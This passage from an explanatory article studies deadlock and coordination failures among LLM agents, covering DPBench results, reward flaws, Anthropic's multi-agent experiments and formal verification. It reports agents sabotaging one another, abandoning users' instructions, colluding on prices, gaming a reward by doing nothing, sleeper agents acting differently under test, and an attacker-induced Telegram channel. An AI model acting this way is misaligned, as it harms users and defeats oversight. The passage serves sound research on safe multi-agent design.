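| Agents | Deadlock when acting simultaneously (95% interval) | Meals per step when acting simultaneously | Deadlock when acting one at a time |
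|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 13.3% (5–30%) | 0.30 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47%) | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74%) | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86%) | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88%) | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97%) | 0.15 | 0% |

When acting simultaneously, all five models deadlocked more often than random agents. With so few runs, GPT-5.2 may be no worse than random, and much of the ranking among the other models could be chance. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok completed about 50% more meals per step than the random agents, so they weren't simply acting at random.

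DPBench uses a weaker definition of deadlock than the classical one. It counts a run as deadlocked once a step ends with every fork taken and no agent holding two. In the left-first ring, that state was final because the agents never put a fork down. In DPBench, any agent could put its fork down at the next step, but the run counts as deadlocked whether or not one would have done so. The percentages therefore measure how often the agents reached this state and give little indication of how long they would have stayed in it.

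Claude's 60 per cent when the agents acted one at a time has a different cause. Those runs were closer to livelock, with agents alternating between waiting and reaching for forks that others held, and none putting a fork down before time ran out. About 36 per cent of Claude's actions were waits, compared with 11 per cent of Gemini's.

The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look. The random agents managed only about 1.4 meals per run among the five of them, and GPT-5.2 about 3.5, so in a typical run somebody went hungry. (Hasan and BusiReddyGari write that they also counted a run as deadlocked if time ran out before everybody had eaten enough. They can't have applied that rule as stated, or the random agents would not have scored zero.)

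### What brought the rate down

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then took the model that had deadlocked most, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied everything around it. The agents acted simultaneously throughout.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt gives the rules but no goal | 100% | 0 |
| Agents remember the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
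| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt asks agents to predict their neighbours | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt gives a timing rule | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt gives an ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages probably fails because all five agents announce their plans before reading anyone else's. Copies of one model tend to announce the same plan, and by the time they notice the clash they have to act. With three rounds, they can read the announcements, change their plans and announce again, which lets them settle on different roles. They then did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick also gained nothing from a single round. Its deadlock rate was 93.3 per cent with messages and 76.7 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

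Under the ordering rule, even-numbered agents must take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This again gives a mixed ring of left-first and right-first products, which can't jam as long as the agents obey. Under the timing rule, agents should sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching for a fork. This makes a jam less likely but doesn't rule it out, because all five could still wait equally long and then reach together.

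Both rules scored zero in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. A guarantee would need far more runs. The evidence for the ordering rule is even weaker, because the average number of meals and the fairness score both have a margin of error of zero, so Gemini probably played much the same game 20 times. That game was also rather unfair, with a score of 0.41 on a scale where 1 means equal shares.

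Ten copies of Gemini deadlocked far less often than five because a deadlock requires every agent in the ring to hold the fork on the same side at once, and any agent can prevent it by waiting or picking the other side. If five agents all hold the fork on the same side in 7.4 per cent of steps, the chance of a deadlock within 30 steps is 90 per cent. If agents act independently, ten of them would do so in 0.074², or about 0.5 per cent, of steps, and the chance of a deadlock within 30 steps would be about 15 per cent. This estimate is crude, since copies of one model are hardly independent, but it is fairly close to the measured 10 per cent.

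Larger groups are not always safer. Agents in a ring can wait for one another in only one circle, which gets longer as agents join. In a shared file store, two agents can deadlock over two files however many others are present, and each new agent adds more pairs that could deadlock.

### Training a model on the task

If prompts can fix the problem, training might too. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Hasan and BusiReddyGari used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, to train the open model Qwen3-14B on a similar ring. Each run has five rounds, and every agent gets one turn per round, in random order. Eating is now a separate action, so a meal takes at least three turns. The table shows results from 30 runs per model, with meals calculated from the published rates.

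| Model | Deadlock | Meals per run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 86.7% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 90% | 0.2 | 0.09 |

Training didn't help. The trained model deadlocked in 27 runs and the original in 26, and the difference in reward is well within chance.

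The reward has an obvious flaw, which Mistral's row shows. Its agents never ate a single meal, yet they scored almost as well as Grok's. The formula is

r = n + 0.5m − 0.3v − 0.1w

where n is 1 if the run ends without deadlock and 0 otherwise, m is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, v is the variance of the agents' meal counts, and w is the share of actions spent deliberately waiting. Mistral avoided deadlock in 83.3 per cent of runs and lost less than 0.01 for waiting, which gives 0.83.

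Under this formula, eating can even lower the reward. In a run of 25 turns, one meal adds 0.02 to the reward but subtracts about 0.05 because the other four agents have eaten nothing. If no agent eats more than once, the meals raise the reward only when at least four of the five agents eat. Another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, produced no output that the software could read as an action, and it received a perfect 1.0 in every setting. The reward gives a lot of weight to a safety property (no deadlock) and almost none to the liveness property that makes the system useful.

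The flawed reward may not have caused the failure, since the trained agents didn't learn to avoid deadlock by doing nothing either. The training was also very short, with 16 updates based on six runs each. The reward peaked at the ninth update and then fell, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari evaluated only the final version. So the result is weak evidence about whether longer training with a better reward would work.

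### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everybody does it, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

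Shared names and titles are fairly harmless, but the same habit can exhaust a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Unlike internet senders that use Reno or Cubic, these agents had no rule for slowing down. Limiting each agent's requests at the server would have contained the damage without changing the agents.

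Something similar happened outside a laboratory game when 11 coding agents worked in parallel through a single Anthropic account key. *HiveMind*, which describes a scheduler for such agents, reports that three failed with connection errors. The other eight finished because they "happened to stagger their requests" (*HiveMind*, 2026) enough to avoid the bottleneck.

Agents can also coordinate too well. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The sellers coordinated smoothly at their customers' expense, and checking for deadlock or starvation would not have revealed the problem.

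### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the ring, all five agents can eat if they take turns. Anthropic also tested a case where the agents' instructions can't all be carried out. Three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours each.

All the models soon concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage one another. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work. One of the four conditions for deadlock, "no forced release", didn't hold, because every agent had enough access to undo what another had done. A deadlock was therefore unlikely, but the agents could keep replacing one another's work indefinitely, which is a livelock.

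How the conflict ended varied greatly by model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting out the others or didn't end. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many of the truces Anthropic observed, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

Agents that reached a truce did not always behave well. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions without asking those users. One agent looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The damage also came before the truce, so the 98 per cent figure is little reassurance to someone who needs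 the program to keep running. An administrator could have prevented the conflict by allowing only one of the three agents to change the program.

### Failures in longer tasks

Mert Cemri and colleagues published the earliest systematic catalogue of how LLM teams fail, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. It sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 200 traces, 42 per cent of failures came from poor specification, such as unclear prompts and roles, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from poor checking of results. A later version covers 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

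MAST is now mainly of historical interest for agents from separate makers. Its teams had one designer and one goal, and the models have changed a great deal since. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that act for different people or companies, each with files and instructions that the others can't see. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios with fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and found 20 types of failure. Several of them correspond closely to the problems in the ring:

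- Some agents asked a colleague for the same thing again and again after the colleague had replied that it was unavailable. In teams that grew over time, whole groups got caught in endless rounds of questions and never handed in any work.
- Lead agents often submitted their work before the others had answered, and did so more often in larger teams. Current agent-to-agent systems give them no way to tell a slow reply from a deadlock.
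- No agent in any run went back to a source to check a factual claim that another agent had made. If one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a website, the whole team believed it and stopped trying.

The last of these matters for any protocol that relies on agents' own reports, such as the probes for finding deadlocks. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe which failures occur, but not how common they are. Automated tools did much of the sorting and may have missed some types of failure.

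Agents can also keep repeating an action that almost always fails. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), 100 agents worked, shopped and ran businesses in a simulated town in Nepal. Actions such as buying food succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, but invitations to talk failed 97 per cent of the time with one model and 95 per cent with another. The invitations usually failed because Regmi and colleagues had limited the number of simultaneous conversations, so the failures don't show that the agents lacked social skills. But the agents received a readable error message thousands of times and kept sending invitations, with no measurable change in behaviour.

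About 98 per cent of attempts to leave a conversation failed, which may be why the town's conversations stayed full. If so, agents held places that others wanted because they couldn't leave. None of the 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation succeeded.

### The protocol or the model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude from DPBench that whether agents coordinate is determined by the protocol, "not by the model's capability". The fall from 90 per cent to zero with an unchanged model is good evidence that the protocol matters a lot. The town results also support this, since two different models failed at the same actions under the same rule. So does TraceFix, where agents with verified protocols got stuck less than half as often as agents with faulty ones.

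But in DPBench the deadlock rate also depended on the model, ranging from 25 to 90 per cent under one fixed protocol. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested most of the changes only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room to improve.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that newer models coordinate better. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. The choice of model made a large difference to how well they coordinated, while telling them to adopt fixed roles or obey a chief executive made little. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running the newer Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their changes. In another test, groups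 of four agents had to pool facts that each held privately in order to make the correct choice. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with between 17 and 36 per cent for groups of the other models.

Outside Anthropic, *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested how well agents running on seven models settled conflicts without negotiating, mostly over who gets a goal that more than one agent wants. With five of the models, agents agreed in the first round in more than 90 per cent of conflicts. With the other two, both Llama models, they did so in 71 and 61 per cent. With every model, the teams finished slightly sooner on average than teams with a fixed rule that favoured the lowest-numbered agent. So a simple rule is not always the most efficient choice, although the teams still needed a random draw for conflicts the agents couldn't settle.

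An older result on larger groups fits this pattern. ScienceAlert's *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that, in experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, copies of Llama 3 70B could agree in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o in groups of about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

Progress is uneven, though. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when its copies took turns in DPBench, but the newer GPT-5.4 deadlocked in 53.3 per cent of runs in the training study, where agents also took turns. The two rings differ in their prompts, turn order and length, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is worse.

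General ability doesn't guarantee coordination. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of three in ALEM, a survival game where some tasks require several agents to act on one target in the same step, or one agent to quickly finish what another has begun. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 had the second-best score of 13 models on ordinary tasks, but earned only 4.2 per cent of the available reward for coordination. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, earned 9.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 17.5 per cent, but its score fell to 5.3 per cent when the agents couldn't exchange messages and to 9.7 per cent when they reasoned less.

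Most plausibly, the rules determine which jams are possible, and the model affects how often agents end up in them. A better model can lower the deadlock rate in the ring, but it can't make the state 11111 unreachable if the agents remain free to enter it. A rule can, if the agents follow it or something enforces it. In a 2025 passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, the MAST researchers similarly argue that better base models will not be enough, because even organisations of capable individuals can fail badly if their structure is flawed.

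Nobody seems to have repeated DPBench's tests of messages and prompts on models from late 2026. Today's best models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because the dining philosophers puzzle is famous and its usual solutions appear in textbooks. For the same reason, a good score on it would be weak evidence of how well agents would coordinate on an unfamiliar street or file store. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found almost no tests of groups of agents in the companies' own safety documents as of August 2026.

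### Groups of models from different companies

Experiments with copies of one model could underestimate or overestimate how well a mixed group would coordinate. Anthropic expects real agents to vary more than its test groups, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably "won't all be Claudes". Copies tend to make the same choice, so a mixed group might jam less often, like the mixed ring of philosophers. But copies also share habits of wording and planning that may help them understand one another, and a mixed group would lack those shared habits.

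The most careful evidence comes from Tessera and colleagues, who also tested six mixed teams in ALEM, with 10 or 20 runs each. They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five did better on ordinary tasks.

Three of the six teams used only Google models, since Google makes both Gemini and Gemma. These are the three that mixed companies:

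| Team | Coordination score of the mixed team | Average of the three models with their own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7% | 6.7% |

If a task needs all three agents to act in the same step, one poor partner makes the whole team fail, so we should expect a mixed team to score below the average of its members even if they understand one another perfectly. GPT-5.4 was in all three teams and scored only 4.2 per cent with its own copies. This is a simpler explanation than misunderstanding between models from different companies, though Tessera and colleagues suggest that mismatched conventions may play a part. Scores also depend on which model takes which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models went from 5.0 to 8.6 per cent when its members swapped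 roles.

The other evidence is more limited. *Emergence World* (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each. Four towns used a single model, and the fifth mixed models from several companies. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. All ten survived in the Gemini town, and none survived in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns. With only one mixed town, the experiment can't show whether mixing models helped or hurt. Reporting a crime had no effect in the simulation, so the results also show how agents behave when rules aren't enforced.

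*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) includes mixed groups of up to 17 players using Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, but those models are old and each combination played only one to three sessions. Shekkizhar and colleagues had different models negotiate contracts as buyer and seller. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, the two sides filed matching contracts but missed gains that better terms would have brought.

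None of these experiments tests the simplest case, in which five models from five companies share one table in the dining philosophers problem. DPBench's code is public, so this experiment would probably take little work to run.

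## Which guarantees survive when the agents are LLMs

Experiments can show how often a group of LLM agents gets stuck, but the rate changes with the model, the prompt and the partners. A guarantee has to hold whatever the model outputs. The main way to get one is to treat the LLM as a component that may return any allowed answer at any moment, and to prove that the property holds in every case.

### Proving a property for every answer

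Suppose LLMs run the five agents in the ring. At each step, an LLM may request either resource beside it, put one back or wait, and the verifier assumes nothing about which it chooses. If a lock server enforces the numbering rule, the earlier proof that no circular wait can form still holds for any LLM, including one not yet trained, because the proof doesn't depend on the agents' policies.

Liveness properties mostly don't survive. A component that may return any allowed answer may answer "wait" every time, so no proof of this kind can show that agent 2 ever gets any work done. The most it can show is that the other agents can't hold agent 2 up for long. If the server takes each resource back after a minute and serves requests in order, agent 2 gets any resource it may ask for within a minute, because it shares each one with only one neighbour. (It could still lose its first resource while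 waiting for the second, so the deadlines need some care.)

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) carried out such a proof for PocketFlow, a small framework that repeatedly gets an action from an LLM and carries it out. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represented the LLM as a function without any code, so the proof has to cover every action of the right type. They proved that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on a list, and takes no more than a set number of steps. If the LLM returns a forbidden action, the framework doesn't carry it out. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. All three limits are safety properties of a single agent, and the proof doesn't cover concurrency.

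Fang (2026), in *AgentVerify*, applies the same idea to model checking. Fang models the LLM as a nondeterministic part of a state machine with about 120 states. Each state records what the agent is interacting with (its memory, a tool, an MCP service or a person) and what it is doing there. Fang supplies 23 temporal-logic templates: six for memory, seven for tools, five for MCP and other skills, and five for interactions with people. One template forbids the agent from ever sending an email after deleting something, and another requires that every MCP request eventually gets a response.

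The experiments checked much less than this design allows. Fang ran an agent based on GPT-4-turbo in 15 synthetic scenarios, recorded what it did, and checked the recordings. A recording shows whether that run broke a rule, but it doesn't cover the other answers the LLM could have given. AgentVerify reached the right verdict in 13 of the 15 scenarios, and a simpler method that checks each action on its own did so in 12. Checking a formula against a complete recording is exact, so AgentVerify's two errors probably came from the formulas or from how the software sorted events into states. AgentVerify's runtime monitor was right in only one scenario, because violations took more steps than the monitor tracked.

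None of the 23 templates covers deadlock or any other interaction between agents. The closest examples for groups of agents are TraceFix, whose model checker tried every choice an LLM might later face, and ZipperGen, whose proofs treat each LLM call as a black box.

### A prompt can't confine an agent

All of these proofs assume that something limits the agent to the allowed answers. Moon and Varshney's proof holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified code. If the agent can also run arbitrary shell commands, it can read any file on the machine despite the proved limit on file reading.

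The lock server has the same weakness. Suppose it revokes agent 2's lock on a file after a minute and grants the lock to agent 3, while agent 2's LLM is still generating a long edit. If agent 2 can write to the disk directly, it may overwrite agent 3's work. To prevent this, the file store itself has to reject the late write.

An instruction in the prompt is no substitute, because LLMs usually follow instructions, but not always. Dantas and colleagues report that, in one test, GPT-5 followed rules about the order of actions 83.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 77.4 per cent of the time. Even a much more reliable model wouldn't be enough for a group. If five agents take 20 steps each, and each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of following the protocol, the chance that all 100 steps follow it is about 37 per cent.

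Both models reached 100 per cent conformance when using Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). Agent-C translates the rules into logic and runs a solver while the LLM generates text, to exclude any continuation that would break a rule. The LLM then produces a permitted action instead of attempting a forbidden one and being blocked. GPT-5 also completed slightly more tasks this way, 70.6 per cent compared with 66.1. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to the claim that such enforcement achieves full conformance, because it rests on two studies in narrow settings.

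### Where the model and the running system differ

Even when software completely confines an agent's actions, gaps remain, including the risk that two agents interpret the same message differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a buyer's agent that sends a supplier's agent an order with three fields: coffee, the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents have followed the protocol, and a proof about the protocol would still be correct. The companies can reduce the risk by agreeing on what each term means and having both agents restate the terms before a deal becomes binding.

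The property can also have the wrong meaning, especially if an LLM writes it. In a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1 per cent of cases but matched the original task in only 24.8 per cent. When Moon and Varshney used Claude models to write their specifications, their template had no field for what one of the agents did, and one version of the process left the nearest field empty. A rule about every entry in that field was then true because the field had no entries, yet the specification passed all three of their quality checks.

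Agents can also affect one another through channels that the model leaves out, such as shared files. A lock server, for example, has no record of an agent waiting for another to leave a note in a shared document. Khan reproduced a fault in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow in which one update to shared data silently overwrites another. New channels can also appear while the system runs. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security researchers Zenity Labs got an agent to set up a Telegram chat with a bot controlled by an attacker.

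Some proofs also assume more than that the LLM gives allowed answers. Khan's model assumes that an LLM always gives the same output for the same input. Systems that record and replay each answer satisfy this assumption, but most deployed agents don't. Without it, Khan's detector can miss outdated data.

An LLM call may never return, and a proof that covers every possible answer doesn't cover that case. The software therefore needs a time limit, and the verifier should treat "no answer within 60 seconds" as one more allowed answer. The proof then has to show that the software handles a timeout correctly, for example by releasing the agent's locks and discarding the real answer if it arrives late. The limit has to be in seconds. Fang limits the wait for an MCP response to 50 steps, but an agent that hangs may not take any steps.

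Moon and Varshney's proof still holds after any update to the LLM, because it assumes nothing about the LLM, but tests and measurements of success rates have to be repeated. If one company updates its agent's LLM, the others may not know they need to repeat their tests unless the companies have agreed to disclose which models they use. Giving an agent a new tool can invalidate the proof even if the LLM stays the same.

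A change may also fail to reach an agent that is already running. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

### How many test runs it would take

No proof of this kind can show that LLM agents will finish their work, so that has to come from testing. Suppose a group fails in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

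(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Khan ran 120 live sessions in which a supervisor withdrew a plan, and no other agent's result still depended on the withdrawn work afterwards. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3/120, or about 2.5 per cent. The TraceFix protocol that contained a circular wait ran nine times without deadlock, which shows only that its deadlock rate was below about 28 per cent.

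A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. One failure raises this to about 47,000 runs, and two failures raise it to about 63,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles 50,000 sessions a day could still fail five times a day.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real use. Both assumptions are doubtful for LLM agents.

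Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a tester runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and every repetition of a scenario ends the same way. The 30,000 runs then contain only 300 independent results, so the upper bound is 1 per cent. Something similar probably happened in DPBench, where one set of 20 runs showed no measurable variation.

Shared mistakes also make agents less effective at checking one another's work. If a planner makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of tasks and a reviewer independently misses 1 per cent of mistakes, one task in 10,000 will contain a serious mistake that goes undetected. If the reviewer is a copy of the planner and misses every mistake the planner makes, the rate is one in 100. Using agents from different companies may help less than one would hope, because the companies are likely to buy their models from the same few suppliers, as Reid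 and colleagues point out.

An agent's partners also change. Suppose ten makers each have three versions of their agent in service. These 30 versions can form 4,960 groups of three if a group can include the same version more than once. Testing every group 30,000 times would take about 149 million runs, and each update would add more groups.

An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case 30,000 clean runs may show only how it behaves in tests. Moon and Varshney cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that distinguish training from deployment and whose hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Reid and colleagues suggest telling the agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that nobody is monitoring it, with everything else unchanged. A difference in behaviour would be a clear warning, but an agent that disregards both statements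 would behave the same way in both sets of runs.

### Models learned from logs

A verifier can also learn a model of an agent's behaviour from its logs and then calculate how likely a failure is. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes software that does this while the agent runs. The software turns the agent's inputs and outputs into events, uses them to update a Markov decision process (a model with states, choices and probabilities), and runs a probabilistic model checker on that model.

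For a small example, take 1,000 occasions in the logs when an agent held one file and waited for another. It got the second file and finished its task 900 times, put the first file back and started again 95 times, and hung while holding the file 5 times. The learned model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9, 0.095 and 0.005. If x is the probability that the agent hangs before it finishes, then

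x = 0.005 + 0.095x

because an agent that starts again faces the same risk as before. The solution is about 0.55 per cent.

The calculation is exact, but the probabilities that go into it are estimates. Five cases in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.16 to 1.2 per cent, so x could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 per cent. If the agent had never hung in the logs, the model would give hanging a probability of zero, and the checker would report it as impossible. But 1,000 cases without a failure rule out only rates above 0.3 per cent (the 3/n rule).

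The choice of states is an assumption too. This model treats the tenth attempt like the first, but an LLM that has already failed nine times may well act differently. The logs also cover the agent's behavior only with the partners it had at the time.

Learned models may be more useful for early warning than as a guarantee. Dantas and colleagues review ProbGuard, which learns a similar model without the choices. In autonomous driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 per cent, and the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of their tasks. Its developers tested it only in those two settings, and neither test involved a group of agents.

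### The largest systems verified so far

Among the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, those that model-checked an agent's plan handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a software engineering task may take hundreds. AgentProof handled the largest inputs, graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it checks a fixed workflow instead of a plan that the LLM makes as it goes. Of the 18 workflows that its developers examined, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval, so even simple checks on a single workflow seem worth doing.

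None of the 38 studies verified several agents acting at the same time. Dantas and colleagues count two of them as multi-agent work: AgentVerify and a method for checking how an LLM assigns tasks to manufacturing robots. Both, however, merge everything into a single automaton.

The survey's figures probably understate what is possible. Its main search ended in May 2026, and a later check found 11 relevant studies that were missing. TraceFix isn't among the 38 either, and its model checker searched 7.7 million states for a group of seven agents. It checked the agents' protocol, not the LLMs that later ran it, but the survey's figures are also for plans and workflow graphs.

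### Agents under separate owners

Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, wrote their August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It doesn't commit the government to any policy. They sort groups of agents by how much governance the owners share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, much as drone operators do.
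- In open environments, no central body sets rules for everyone.

The three robotaxis in Austin don't fit any of these well, because traffic law applies to all of them but no common framework seems to cover how their software interacts.

When agents have different owners, no company can test the whole group alone, because it can't run the others' agents. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They propose that federated agreements require joint testing and provide a realistic shared test environment, with the results open to all participants. Without such an environment, a company can build stand-ins for its partners' agents, for instance from copies of its own agent. The results then depend on how well it guesses how the partners' agents behave.

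Owners also need records they can combine after something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign a log of what its own agents did, in a form that reveals whether the company changed it later. The signature doesn't prove that the logged actions took place.

For open environments, they advise assuming that any other agent may be hostile. A company can then either limit its agent to a narrow set of actions or rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are still immature. Limiting the actions fits well with a proof that covers every answer, because a shorter list of allowed actions makes the guarantee stronger.

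Standards for testing agents together are at an early stage. Reid and colleagues cite official documents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and from the Australian Signals Directorate with its Five Eyes partners as guidance on single agents. For joint testing, they point to the Scaling Trust programme of the British research agency ARIA, among other efforts to build environments where agents compete and cooperate. They treat a standing test arena for agents from several owners as an open research problem. Drone traffic is further along because its service providers already have the InterUSS tests.
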